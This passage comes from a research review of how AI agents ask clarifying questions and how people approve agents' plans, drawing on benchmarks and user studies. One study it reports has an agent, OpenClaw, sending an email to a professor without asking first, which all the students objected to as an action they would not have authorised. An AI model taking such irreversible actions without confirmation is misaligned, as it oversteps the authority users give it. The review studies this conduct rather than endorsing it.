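The researchers also checked how many questions matched a latent intent. As in HiL-Bench, precision is the share of questions that hit a target and recall is the share of targets covered. The targets here are the latent intents. The paper's definitions appear to swap the two measures, but only the standard meanings fit its results, because its "precision" falls as the model asks more questions, and asking more shouldn't reduce the number of intents covered.

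| Source of the questions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's built-in step | 9.25% | 6.03% |
| OpenAI's clarifying step | 11.32% | 6.96% |
| CollabLLM | 18.00% | 12.68% |
| IntentRL | 36.44% | 27.49% |

Comparing recall favors IntentRL, because it had nine rounds and the built-in steps are designed for a single exchange. Precision is a fairer comparison, although IntentRL had trained on intents drawn from the same benchmark. For the OpenAI row, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 with the sample instructions from OpenAI's developer guide rather than testing ChatGPT itself.

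OpenAI's clarifying step covered only 7% of the intents, but it produced 44% of the gain that IntentRL did with the same agent. Either a few answers help a lot, or the matching method fails to count some useful questions. A low match rate is therefore weak evidence that a clarifying step is useless.

The result for Qwen on PDR-Bench is more worrying. This benchmark pairs real research tasks with profiles of real users and grades how well each report suits its user. Qwen's built-in clarification step lowered the personalisation score from 5.73 to 4.59, while OpenAI's raised its agent's score from 5.29 to 5.99. General report quality also fell with Qwen's step, from 6.71 to 5.29. A badly chosen question could explain why a report suited the user less, but it's harder to see why it would also make the report shallower and less clear. The problem may be how Qwen's agent used the answer. Luo and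 colleagues don't explain the drop.

On a third benchmark, Rigorous Bench, even IntentRL raised the quality of Qwen's reports by less than two points. Many of the benchmark's tasks concern recent events, such as new model releases, that postdate the question-asking model's training data. Without a search tool, that model was unlikely to identify what was ambiguous, much like Trinh and colleagues' agent without its database.

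### When the answers come from the marking scheme

IntentRL's design favours asking questions, because some of the simulated user's answers come from the same rubric that grades the report. If the model asks whether the report should cover market structure, the answer may reveal something the grader will reward. The simulated user must also reply with every detail of the relevant intent. A real user might not care about market structure, or might want something the rubric doesn't reward.

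The gains still mean something, since a good rubric describes what a reader would want, but the experiment can't separate better understanding of the user from advance knowledge of the marking scheme. PDR-Bench should have less of this problem, because its tasks come with user profiles. IntentRL raised the personalisation scores of all four agents on PDR-Bench by 8–15%, compared with 7–23% for the overall scores on DeepResearch Bench.

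*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar difficulty. It uses shortened versions of all 100 DeepResearch Bench requests, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions from a reference report for the full request. The score measures how closely the agent's report resembles that reference, not whether the report is accurate. Across seven models, questions raised the average score by 6.39 points. Scores were similar when the simulated user had only a summary of the reference, 10–20% of its original length, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on giving the agent fine details from it.

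Even with such a well-informed user, asking questions lowered the score in 19.9% of cases and raised it in 74.4%. Some of the losses are probably due to chance, since two runs of the same agent rarely produce the same report. The gains were largest for weak models, contrary to Luo and colleagues' conclusion. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose 11.0 points from 54.8, and GPT-5.1's rose 3.4 points from 75.6.

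For *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues built 518 queries from real Baidu searches and removed details such as the time or place. A simulated user answered clarifying questions. It saw only the full query, not the marking scheme, and had to reply "unknown" if the query didn't contain the answer. A research agent, WebDancer, then searched with the clarified query. The score measured how much of the information found in an earlier search with the full query was recovered.

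Asking one question raised the average score from 19.4 to between 22.5 and 26.5, depending on which model asked it. Scores rose with all three graders, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the grader. GPT-5.2's question added 7.0 points when Baidu's ERNIE model graded the answers, but only 2.1 with a GPT grader and 2.4 with a Claude grader.

Between 60% and 70% of the first questions got the reply "unknown". Questions only about location went unanswered most often (75–87%), yet about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions concerned location. The rule for replying "unknown" probably makes asking look less useful than it is. Someone who searches for the best universities may have a region in mind without typing it, and could easily answer if asked. IntentRL's simulated user probably makes asking look more useful than it is, because it has opinions on many things that a real user may never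 have considered.

### How many questions, and when

Luo and colleagues tested between three and twelve rounds of clarifying questions. Going from three rounds to nine raised the share of intents covered from 14% to 27%, but lowered the share of questions that matched an intent from 43% to 36%. The reports kept improving up to nine rounds. With twelve, the model uncovered only slightly more intents, and the reports got worse.

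Nine questions is the best number for that simulated user, which probably has more to reveal than most people. If 36% of the nine questions uncover an intent, and together they cover 27% of the user's list of intents, the list has about twelve items. A real product manager might have two or three firm preferences and lose patience long before the ninth question.

In other tests, most of the gain came with fewer questions. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 scored 26.5 with one question, 27.1 with two and 26.3 with three, while ERNIE's score kept rising, from 23.5 to 28.3. A second or third question helped mainly by raising the chance of getting at least one usable answer. GPT-5.2 got no usable answer in 19% of cases with three questions, compared with 62% with one.

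*IDRBench* also provides evidence on whether one round of questions at the start is enough. Its agents could ask once during planning, up to three times during the research and once before writing. Feng and colleagues tested each stage separately with two models on 30 tasks.

| When the agent could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| Planning only | 75.8 | 62.3 |
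| Research only | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Before writing only | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| All stages | 78.4 | 63.2 |

Planning was the best single stage for asking questions with both models, although it allowed only one turn and the research stage allowed three. That one turn produced about nine-tenths of the gain from asking at every stage for Llama, but less than half for Gemini, where questions during the research also helped. The comparison doesn't isolate timing, because agents that could ask at every stage could also ask more questions. Still, it suggests that a product with only an opening question gets a useful share of the benefit, and that this share varies a lot between models.

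### Ambiguities that appear during a search

As in HiL-Bench, some ambiguities appear only after the agent starts work. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied these in *When Search Agents Should Ask* using DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step search tasks from Tencent and Tsinghua University. The tasks are mostly in Chinese and contain 463 ambiguous points. One describes a city that ranks among the top three for beer festivals, which could be Munich if the ranking is worldwide or Harbin if it covers only China.

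Over a quarter of the ambiguous points are false premises. One task mentions a country known as the "Land of Hajimi", a nickname the researchers made up. If the agent asks about it, the simulated user admits to misremembering and corrects it to the "Land of Windmills", meaning the Netherlands. Agents noticed false premises more easily than most other ambiguities, probably because the search results contradicted them. When an agent chooses the wrong one of two real candidates, such as two cities, it gets no such warning and continues the task with the wrong one.

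The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the tasks correctly, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 39.8%. With the ambiguity removed, Doubao reached 71.4% and Gemini 81.0%. Warning the models that a request might be ambiguous helped them notice ambiguities much more often, but average accuracy across ten models rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%, with Gemini gaining 12 points and Claude losing one.

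Tao and colleagues then compared what the agents did at 146 ambiguous points that nine models had all reached. Agents that searched and then asked the user got past the point 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed after at most three searches and 51.9% for those that guessed after more than three. The researchers argue that an agent that keeps searching has often already found several candidates, and that further searches can't reveal which one the user meant.

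That explanation is plausible, but the figures don't prove that extra searching does harm. Agents may search longer at harder points, and for four of the nine models the two guessing rates were within 2.5 points of each other. The 93.4% is also inflated, because the simulated user has a clue written to resolve that specific ambiguity. The safer conclusion is that extra searching was a poor substitute for asking.

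The agents almost never asked a question before searching, at most seven times per model across the 146 ambiguous points. DiscoBench therefore can't show how many of these ambiguities an opening question would have caught. Doubao recognised more of the ambiguous points at high reasoning effort (47%) than at medium effort (37%). In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, by contrast, reasoning models asked fewer questions when they reasoned more.

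*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets a harsher test. Each of its 210 questions describes an obscure answer using only features that it shares with a famous one. For example, the description of Hornussen, a Swiss team sport, also fits baseball. The simulated user can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". GPT-5 did best, answering 13.7% of the questions correctly, although it reached 68% when given the missing details. On a sample of 50 questions, it reached 40% when the researchers forced it to ask at least eight times, twice its best score when asking was optional. GPT-4o-mini chose to ask far more often than GPT-5 but hardly benefited.

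Two commercial products, OpenAI's deep research and ByteDance's Doubao Deep Search, did no better, scoring 6.7% and 10.0%. But the researchers had rewritten any question that at least two of three models could answer without asking. *InteractComp* therefore shows how agents fail when guessing cannot work, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary requests mislead them. The models tested are also old. Newer ones do much better on HiL-Bench, so they would probably do better on both search tests too.

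### Answers from real people

Feng and colleagues ran the most direct check on simulated answers, a small test in which two people answered Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions on ten tasks. The average score was 71.3 without questions, 76.8 with the people's answers and 78.4 with simulated ones, so human answers produced about three-quarters of the gain from simulated ones. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and the questions were about research requests taken from a benchmark. The score measured how closely reports resembled a fixed reference report, so it doesn't show whether either person would have preferred the result.

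A better test would start with people who want the report. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) takes this approach and argues that research on personalised reports needs real users. Participants in its 90-minute sessions supplied five papers that represented their research interests and three questions they wanted a deep research system to answer. Such participants can judge a report against their own purpose, including parts of that purpose they would never have thought to write down.

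Real users can also change their minds, unlike IntentRL's simulated user. *InterDeepResearch* (2026) concluded from an initial study and prototypes that users should be able to pause the research, add requirements and redirect it as new findings appear. Users who work this way may need fewer questions at the start, but they have to keep paying attention while the agent works.

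## What questions cost the people who answer them

A simulated user can answer nine questions in a row without tiring or losing its place in other work, but a question can burden a real person in up to four ways. It takes time to answer, may require them to decide something they haven't thought about, and may interrupt other work. If they have walked away, the agent also sits idle until they return. The value-of-information formula combines these burdens into one number, *c*, although a question can be a small burden in one way and a large one in another.

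### Where people want to be asked

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The agent looked up a tuition deadline, compared three internship offers, planned a two-day schedule, checked which file to submit for a course, and wrote and sent an email to a professor. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

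The wish to be asked first averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks, and trust was also lowest for the email. High stakes alone don't explain this, because submitting the wrong file could ruin a grade. But the agent only named the file, which the student could check, while the email went to another person and couldn't be recalled. In their comments, all 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, including one who acknowledged telling it to send the email once it was written.

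The researchers call this delegation regret, meaning regret about an action that the agent did competently but the user would not have authorised. Eight students had a milder reaction to the schedule task. The schedule was useful, but they were surprised that the agent had saved a file.

The email also had the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of the unease may have been about quality. The researchers asked students for the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invites complaints. No group saw a preview, so the study can't show whether students would have read one carefully. The students also wanted something closer to a permission prompt than a clarifying question. The internship scenario, for example, already stated the student's priorities, so the agent had little to clarify.

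### Seconds to answer, longer to decide

Simple questions take little time to answer. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), participants were given a product to find in an online catalogue by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions about it. They averaged 7.1 seconds per answer and 11.4 questions per product, or about 80 seconds per product. Only 14% said they stopped because they were tired.

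In that version, the system used the correct answer whatever the person said. A second group used a system that relied on their actual answers, 12% of which were wrong. They answered 21 questions on average, and 34% stopped from fatigue. Wrong answers seem to have nearly doubled the work, because the system kept searching in the wrong place. These participants had just read a description of the product, whereas the product manager has no description of the ideal report to consult and would probably need longer for each answer.

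*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) studied the effort people spend working out what they want. In its method, GATE, a language model questions a person for up to five minutes and then predicts that person's decisions in new cases. The 388 participants gave their views on which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or what counts as a valid email address. Some wrote a paragraph of instructions instead of answering questions.

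People generally found answering the model's questions no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less so. Answering yes-or-no questions and judging examples were the easiest. Yes-or-no questions also led to better predictions than written instructions in all three subjects, though not always by a statistically significant margin. People also described their own preferences wrongly when writing instructions. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

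This comparison favors questions because the alternative was to describe one's preferences in detail. For someone who would otherwise type a one-line request, answering a question is extra effort. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) found such an increase in a writing task. People who had to engage with the task before the AI would help rated their effort at 5.15 on average, compared with 4.47 for people with an ordinary chatbot. The study detected no difference in frustration or satisfaction, so the extra effort doesn't seem to have annoyed them much.

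Answering questions can also take more time without taking more effort. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an interview with a language model took longer than a structured manual method of stating preferences, but people found it no more mentally demanding and slightly less frustrating.

### Why poor questions are tiring

Counting questions misses much of the burden of answering them. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) had two annotators compare pairs of customer-service conversations, including 60 pairs in which both conversations had the same number of questions. A language model rated how worthwhile each question was, based on whether the agent needed the answer and could get it only from the user. Asking customers to confirm their only order, for example, would score badly.

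Excluding ties, the annotators found the conversation with the less worthwhile questions more tiring about 74% of the time. The number of words in the questions predicted their choice only 57% of the time, close to chance. There were only two annotators, and they read the conversations without answering any questions, but the result is plausible because people resent being asked for something the agent should already know.

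In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues studied search engine users who did have to deal with poor questions. They gave 89 people web search tasks, such as planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. A good question asked which Bellevue they meant and offered five options. A poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1–5) | Time per session | Relevant results found |
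|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 67 s | 1.9 |
| Good ones only | 3.65 | 90 s | 3.0 |
| Poor ones only | 3.00 | 69 s | 2.2 |
| One at every search, at least one of them good | 3.32 | 109 s | 2.5 |

People who saw only good questions spent longer but found more, and they were the most satisfied of these groups. Mixing in worse questions cancelled the gain in satisfaction. The differences in satisfaction are small for a study of this size. Longer sessions also had more chances to include a good question, which inflates the time in the last row. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), a larger study by some of the same researchers, also found that good questions helped, while poor and even middling ones did harm.

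A poor question from an agent could be worse than one from a search engine. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that web searchers can ignore a question and go straight to the results. If an agent stops to wait for an answer, the user has no results to use in the meantime.

### Interruptions and absence

A question the agent asks after starting work will probably interrupt something else the user is doing. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, with no loss of quality. But they reported more stress, time pressure, frustration and effort, so a company that measured only its users' output would miss the harm.

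The timing of an interruption matters too. Adamczyk and Bailey interrupted people at different points in a task and reported in *If Not Now, When?* (2004) that some points affected people's emotional state more than others. *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (2005), which they wrote with Iqbal, cites evidence that waiting for a better moment reduces the harm from interruptions. An agent would struggle to choose that moment because it usually can't see what else the user is doing.

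*Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000) found that people took longer to deal with messages irrelevant to their current task, and longer to get back to work afterwards. An agent's question may have the same effect because, although it is relevant to the task the user delegated, the user has often moved on to other work by the time it arrives. The people in these older studies weren't waiting for a result they had asked for, though, and might have been more tolerant of interruptions if they had been.

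If the user has left, a question mainly causes delay. Suppose the product manager requests a report that takes 30 minutes to produce, then goes to a meeting. The agent stops after 5 minutes to ask a question. The product manager returns at 30 minutes, answers in ten seconds, and waits another 25 minutes, so the report is ready after 55 minutes instead of 30.

The experiments here don't measure this kind of delay. The closest is *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), in which 16 people waited for an agent with and without a side tool called Sidecar. With Sidecar, their median rating for progress made during the wait rose from 2 to 5 out of 7, and for sense of involvement from 3.5 to 5. Reported effort also rose, from 3 to 4.5, though the evidence for that is weaker. People who stay at the screen may therefore welcome something to do, which could include answering questions, but this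 doesn't help someone who is in a meeting.

### Answering questions makes people check less

Questions have another drawback that users may not notice. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half received a recommendation immediately, while the other half first answered two multiple-choice questions and received a recommendation that followed their choices. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of the stated requirements. For example, a user who wanted to install a lock personally and needed it within a week might be offered one they could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive.

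People who answered questions were somewhat more satisfied than those who didn't (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7), felt better understood, and mostly didn't find the questions a burden. But they spent less time reading the recommendation (55 seconds on average against 81) and accepted more of the faulty recommendations unchanged (52% against 39%). They accepted faulty recommendations more often when the fault concerned a topic they had answered a question about (60%) than when it concerned another topic (43%).

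Part of this is reasonable, since a recommendation that follows the user's preferences needs fewer changes. People who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct recommendations. They explicitly pointed out 30% of the faults, against 38% for people who hadn't answered questions, but that difference could be due to chance. The comparison between topics is stronger evidence, because the same people saw both kinds of fault. A product manager who has just told the agent "closed-source only" may likewise assume that it has handled everything about the choice of products, and not notice that two of the prices are a year old.

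### Ways to make a question cheaper

Asking fewer questions is the obvious remedy, but the best evidence on limits comes from simulated customers. Zhang and colleagues found that limiting agents to one question per task lowered their measure of the user's burden by 73% and kept 49% of the benefit of asking. A limit of two lowered the burden by 52% and kept 71% of the benefit, and a limit of three lowered it by 36% and kept 80%. Telling the agents to ask sparingly, without a limit, lowered it by 16%. The right limit depends on the model. On telecom support tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked an average of 1.6 questions and gained 32 points from them, while the much older GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5. On research tasks, where the simulated user held up to 20 hidden clues, limits of one to eight questions reduced the burden little and weren't clearly worthwhile.

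Evidence from human participants better supports offering concrete options. GATE's participants found yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing instructions. Zheng and colleagues got low effort ratings for questions with two options, each stating a benefit and a drawback, but didn't test the same questions without options. The number of options seems to matter little. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied about 75 million displays of clarifying questions in Bing. Questions with three, four or five options drew almost the same share of clicks, and those with two drew a slightly smaller share.

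The wording made a much bigger difference. Questions that fit only certain searches, such as "Who are you shopping for?", drew far more clicks than ones that fit almost any search, such as "What would you like to know about this?". This is only weak evidence, because different wordings appeared with different searches and a click doesn't prove that the question was easy. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) similarly found that questions focused on one aspect of a search were more useful. It also found longer questions more useful, so cutting detail to shorten a question may be a mistake.

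A stated default, such as "I'll cover only commercial products unless you say otherwise", could reduce all four costs. The user can agree by doing nothing, and the agent can carry on if nobody is there. None of these studies tested a default with people. Bing's records suggest that a default would often be right, since users sometimes strongly favor one option. When Bing asked which version of Windows people wanted, "Windows 10" got over ten times as many clicks as the other versions. But a user who would disagree may not read the default, and the agent may then take silence as agreement.

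### Questions or a quick first draft

Some people would rather correct a quick draft than answer any questions. The students' ratings give some support for this. The students felt little need for the agent to ask before it compared internships or planned their schedule, and they could reject either result as they would a draft.

Zheng and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct comparison. The group that answered no questions got recommendations with the unstated preferences filled in at random, and could then ask for changes. They asked to change a preference in only 19% of cases, compared with 11% in the group that answered questions. Most of the random choices were therefore good enough, although people might have been more particular if they had been paying for the lock.

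The group without questions then spent about 46 seconds longer reading and evaluating each recommendation. Asking first was quicker overall if the two questions took less time than that to answer, but the researchers didn't report how long they took. Some of the time saved also came from people checking less, so not all of it was a benefit.

These recommendations were only about 200 words long, and people who had answered no questions spent 81 seconds reading one. At that pace, a 5,000-word research report would take over half an hour to read, plus the time the agent spent writing it. Most people would skim it, but even skimming takes longer than saying whether the report should compare products, so an agent can save users time by asking for details they already know before it writes a full draft.

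Drafts have the advantage when users can't state their preference but recognise it when they see it. With email addresses, the only GATE method that clearly improved the model's predictions was showing people examples, which work like very small drafts, and asking whether each was acceptable.

Drafts also depend on the user noticing what is wrong. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?*, 21 people each saw one recommendation that broke a requirement and one with a factual error. Six spotted the broken requirement and one spotted the factual error. A user will probably notice that a report is too technical for its readers, but may not notice that the agent has assumed the wrong budget, so the agent should ask about the budget.

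Finally, an agent can safely write a draft without asking questions only if it doesn't act on the draft before the user sees it. The students would probably have been happy for OpenClaw to write the email without asking anything if it had shown them the text before sending it.

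## Experiments on people approving plans

The students who objected to OpenClaw's email wanted a chance to stop it, but a preview helps only if people notice what is wrong. In the product manager's case, review was worthwhile only if *d*, the share of wrong plans the user catches, was above about 16%. Researchers have measured something close to *d* by showing people plans with known faults.

### Six plans, three of them flawed

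In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks and an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a numbered plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. About half of the participants could rewrite, add, delete or split steps, and the rest could not change the plan. About half of the people in each of these groups could approve, correct or replace each action as the assistant worked, much as with permission prompts. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

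Three of the original plans had a fault. For each plan, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted that carrying it out could produce a correct outcome.

| Task | Fault in the original plan | Trusted the plan (no editing) | Quality, original | Quality, after editing | Success, original plan | Success, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two trades in one step | 80–89% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% |
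| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 79–89% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| TV repair booking | A last step that matched none of the assistant's tools | 90–97% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% |
| Alarms | None | 94–97% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% |
| Flights | None | 84–87% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Quality is the researchers' rating out of 5. The success rates are for the two groups that could not step in during the work.

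Only 3 to 21% of participants who couldn't edit a flawed plan distrusted it, depending on the task and the group. Averaged over the tasks, the two groups trusted 86% and 89% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones, so their trust was practically unrelated to a plan's quality.

He and colleagues counted the credit card plan as flawed although it worked in 78% of unattended runs, so people who trusted it were marked wrong even though they were usually right about the outcome. The currency plan is a fairer test because it failed every time. The request was to buy euros and then sell dollars, and the plan put both trades under one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it never made the second trade. The fault was still easy to miss, because both trades appeared in the plan and only someone who remembered the one-action rule from the tutorial would have seen a problem.

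The same people did much better once they saw the result. After the currency task had run, 44–48% distrusted the outcome, while 11–20% had distrusted the plan. This supports the case for showing people a quick draft, but results can also mislead. On the Japan trip, the assistant usually picked an itinerary that conflicted with the request, and only 37–38% of the people who couldn't edit judged the outcome correctly.

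### What editing did to the plans

Of the 121 participants in the two groups that could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times and split them 126 times, although splitting was the repair the currency plan needed. Average plan quality fell from 3.8 to 3.6 in one group and 3.7 in the other, mostly because participants made sound plans worse.

Editing the plan had a statistically reliable effect on success in only two tasks. It raised success on the currency task from zero to 10% in one group and 13% in the other. On the alarm task, it lowered success from 95% to 75% when nobody could step in later.

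Across all six tasks, the assistant succeeded 54% of the time when people were not involved, 53% when they could only step in, 47% when they could only edit the plan, and 56% when they could do both. Those differences could be due to chance. Stepping in helped reliably only on the Japan trip, where it raised success with the original plan from 6% to 23%. Editing raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration. It also made people less confident in the plans, but no better at judging whether the plans were good.

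With these catch rates, plan approval would be a net loss in the product manager's example. The six distrust rates for flawed plans average about 13%, which is below the break-even rate even before subtracting the harm from bad edits. But the participants had little reason to be careful, because they earned a bonus of only five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, and no real money moved between accounts. People paying off their own credit cards would probably read the plans more closely.

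The success rates are also out of date. GPT-3.5-turbo failed in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a plan with the top rating, and current agents carry out plans far more reliably. It's less clear how the share of flawed plans that people catch would change. Better models write fewer flawed plans, but people who have learned to expect good plans may be less likely to notice a bad one.

People can catch more faults when they can see everything they need for the check. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, showed 30 people plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Half of the plans from OpenAI's GPT-4o were wrong. Participants judged 76% of GPT-4o's plans correctly, so they rejected at least half of the wrong ones. When participants could have a plan revised from a step they chose, their trust rose and their accuracy fell, but neither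 change was statistically significant with so few people. Explanations improved accuracy, but only because participants learned from each one whether the plan was correct. The study is too small, and the puzzles too artificial, to support a conclusion about approving an agent's plan.

### Preferred plans and helpful plans

Picking the better of two plans should be easier than finding a fault in one. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can pick the more helpful plan. The study used 126 participants and 300 maths and trivia questions, each with two plans written by a language model. Participants chose the plan they expected to help them more, then were randomly assigned one of the two to follow. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan. They rated each plan by how accurately and quickly people answered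 with it, adjusting for each person's skill.

The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% by chance. Individuals also did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen, so the mismatch between preference and helpfulness wasn't just due to different plans suiting different people.

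These participants followed the plans themselves, whereas a user who approves a plan usually leaves the work to an agent. Balepur and colleagues also had a GPT-4o agent follow the same plans using the ReAct method. The plan people preferred worked better for the agent on 55% of the maths questions and 49% of the trivia questions, so people were no better at choosing plans for the agent than for themselves.

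Noise probably explains part of this low accuracy. Only about seven people followed each plan on average, so the researchers must sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful, which pulls any predictor's accuracy towards 50%. None of the predictors they tried, including models trained to score answers, got above 63%.

People tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Such features explained only 12–14% of the variation in preferences, and none of the variation in how much the maths plans helped. For trivia, shorter plans did help somewhat, so preferring them was not always a mistake.

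The 129 cases in which most people preferred the worse plan show how a plan's appearance can mislead. For one maths question, every participant chose a plan with neatly parallel steps that led to a wrong answer, over a correct plan that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. For a question about the film-maker Andrew Stanton's notable works, people preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over one that mentioned "major films", but searching for "biggest box office hit" brought up an irrelevant page. Nobody could have seen that fault by reading the plan, because it depended on the search results.

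### Why a fluent plan is hard to reject

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, even when it is wrong. According to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people avoid the effort of analysing each suggestion and rely on a general impression of the system's competence. An explanation can strengthen that impression just by being there, and a tidy numbered plan may well do the same. One of He and colleagues' participants wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

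Rejecting a plan also takes more work than accepting it. Users can accept a plan if they see nothing wrong, but to reject it they have to find a particular fault, and nothing on the page shows that a step is missing. A faulty plan may also be mostly fine, like the credit card plan, which usually worked. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that when a language model's output is partly correct, it is harder to measure whether people rely on it too much.

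Buçinca and colleagues measured the effect of wrong AI suggestions on people's decisions. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw its suggestion with an explanation followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the wrong suggestions misled many people who could have answered correctly alone.

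The researchers also tested three cognitive forcing functions, designs that push people to think before they accept advice. Participants had to either click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. These groups followed wrong suggestions 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. This was a real improvement, but 27% is still well short of 49%.

Across all questions, however, the forcing designs made almost no difference (57% correct against 56%). Participants apparently lost most of their gains because they also second-guessed the AI when it was right, much as participants in the study by He and colleagues damaged sound plans. People also tended to like and trust the AI less in the designs where they did better when its suggestions were wrong, so a company that goes by user ratings has little reason to adopt one.

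Before seeing the plan they are asked to approve, the product manager could write down two things the report must contain. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) offers a little indirect support for this. In that study, 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave plausible misinformation, and those it misled least tended to read the task details carefully at the start. But they may simply have been more careful people.

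### Prompts that make people question a plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, applied the idea to plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, each with an AI's plan and the draft that followed from it. Three plans had a planted fault, which carried over into the draft. One had an incorrect step, one lacked an essential step and one had irrelevant steps. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

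Ghosh and colleagues found that people who did the assumptions exercise accepted fewer faulty plans and drafts than people who did the "what if" exercise. This was the only statistically significant difference in overreliance. They conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively, but their results don't establish that it works better than no exercise. The difference could mean that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance or that the "what if" exercise increased it.

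A further analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, gave the opposite result, with estimated accuracy of 33% with the assumptions exercise and 52% with no exercise. In that analysis people also did better on tasks with planted faults, but in the raw data they did worse, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

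The researchers also watched 12 other people work through some of the tasks. Five went to the draft first, four read the plan first, and three used the plan only as a reference. The exercises led people to inspect steps they had skipped. If a product shows only the plan, no draft competes with it for the user's attention, but the user also has no example of what the plan will produce.

### Tests with a working agent

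More recently, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web agent with an editable plan, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They first observed 12 employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, who ran three tasks at the same time. In the runs that had no technical trouble and didn't run out of time, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

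Some of these errors could not have appeared in any plan. In most of the failed recipe collections, the agent did not scroll down to a section that listed more dishes. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed it. Even a perfect review of the plan will miss such errors, so users still need to check the result.

In later studies, participants reviewed finished work instead of plans. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The sample is small,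 but a clearer display of a plan may likewise make users more confident without making them more accurate.

### Faulty plans and misread goals

All of these accuracy figures come from tasks whose goals the researchers supplied. Participants read a request someone else had written, then judged a plan or a result against it. This tests whether people can spot errors, but plan approval is also meant to show users whether the agent has misunderstood what they want.

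The product manager's plan about ReAct is competent, but it is for a different report. People should notice that much more easily than the fault in the currency plan, which takes some knowledge of how the agent works to find. They may therefore catch misread goals more often than the catch rates from these experiments suggest.

They could also be too high, because a participant with a written request can compare it with the plan line by line. A user with a latent intent can compare the plan only with their own sense of what they want. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people change their idea of a correct result as the agent worked. The plan itself may also influence what users want, as the options in a question can.

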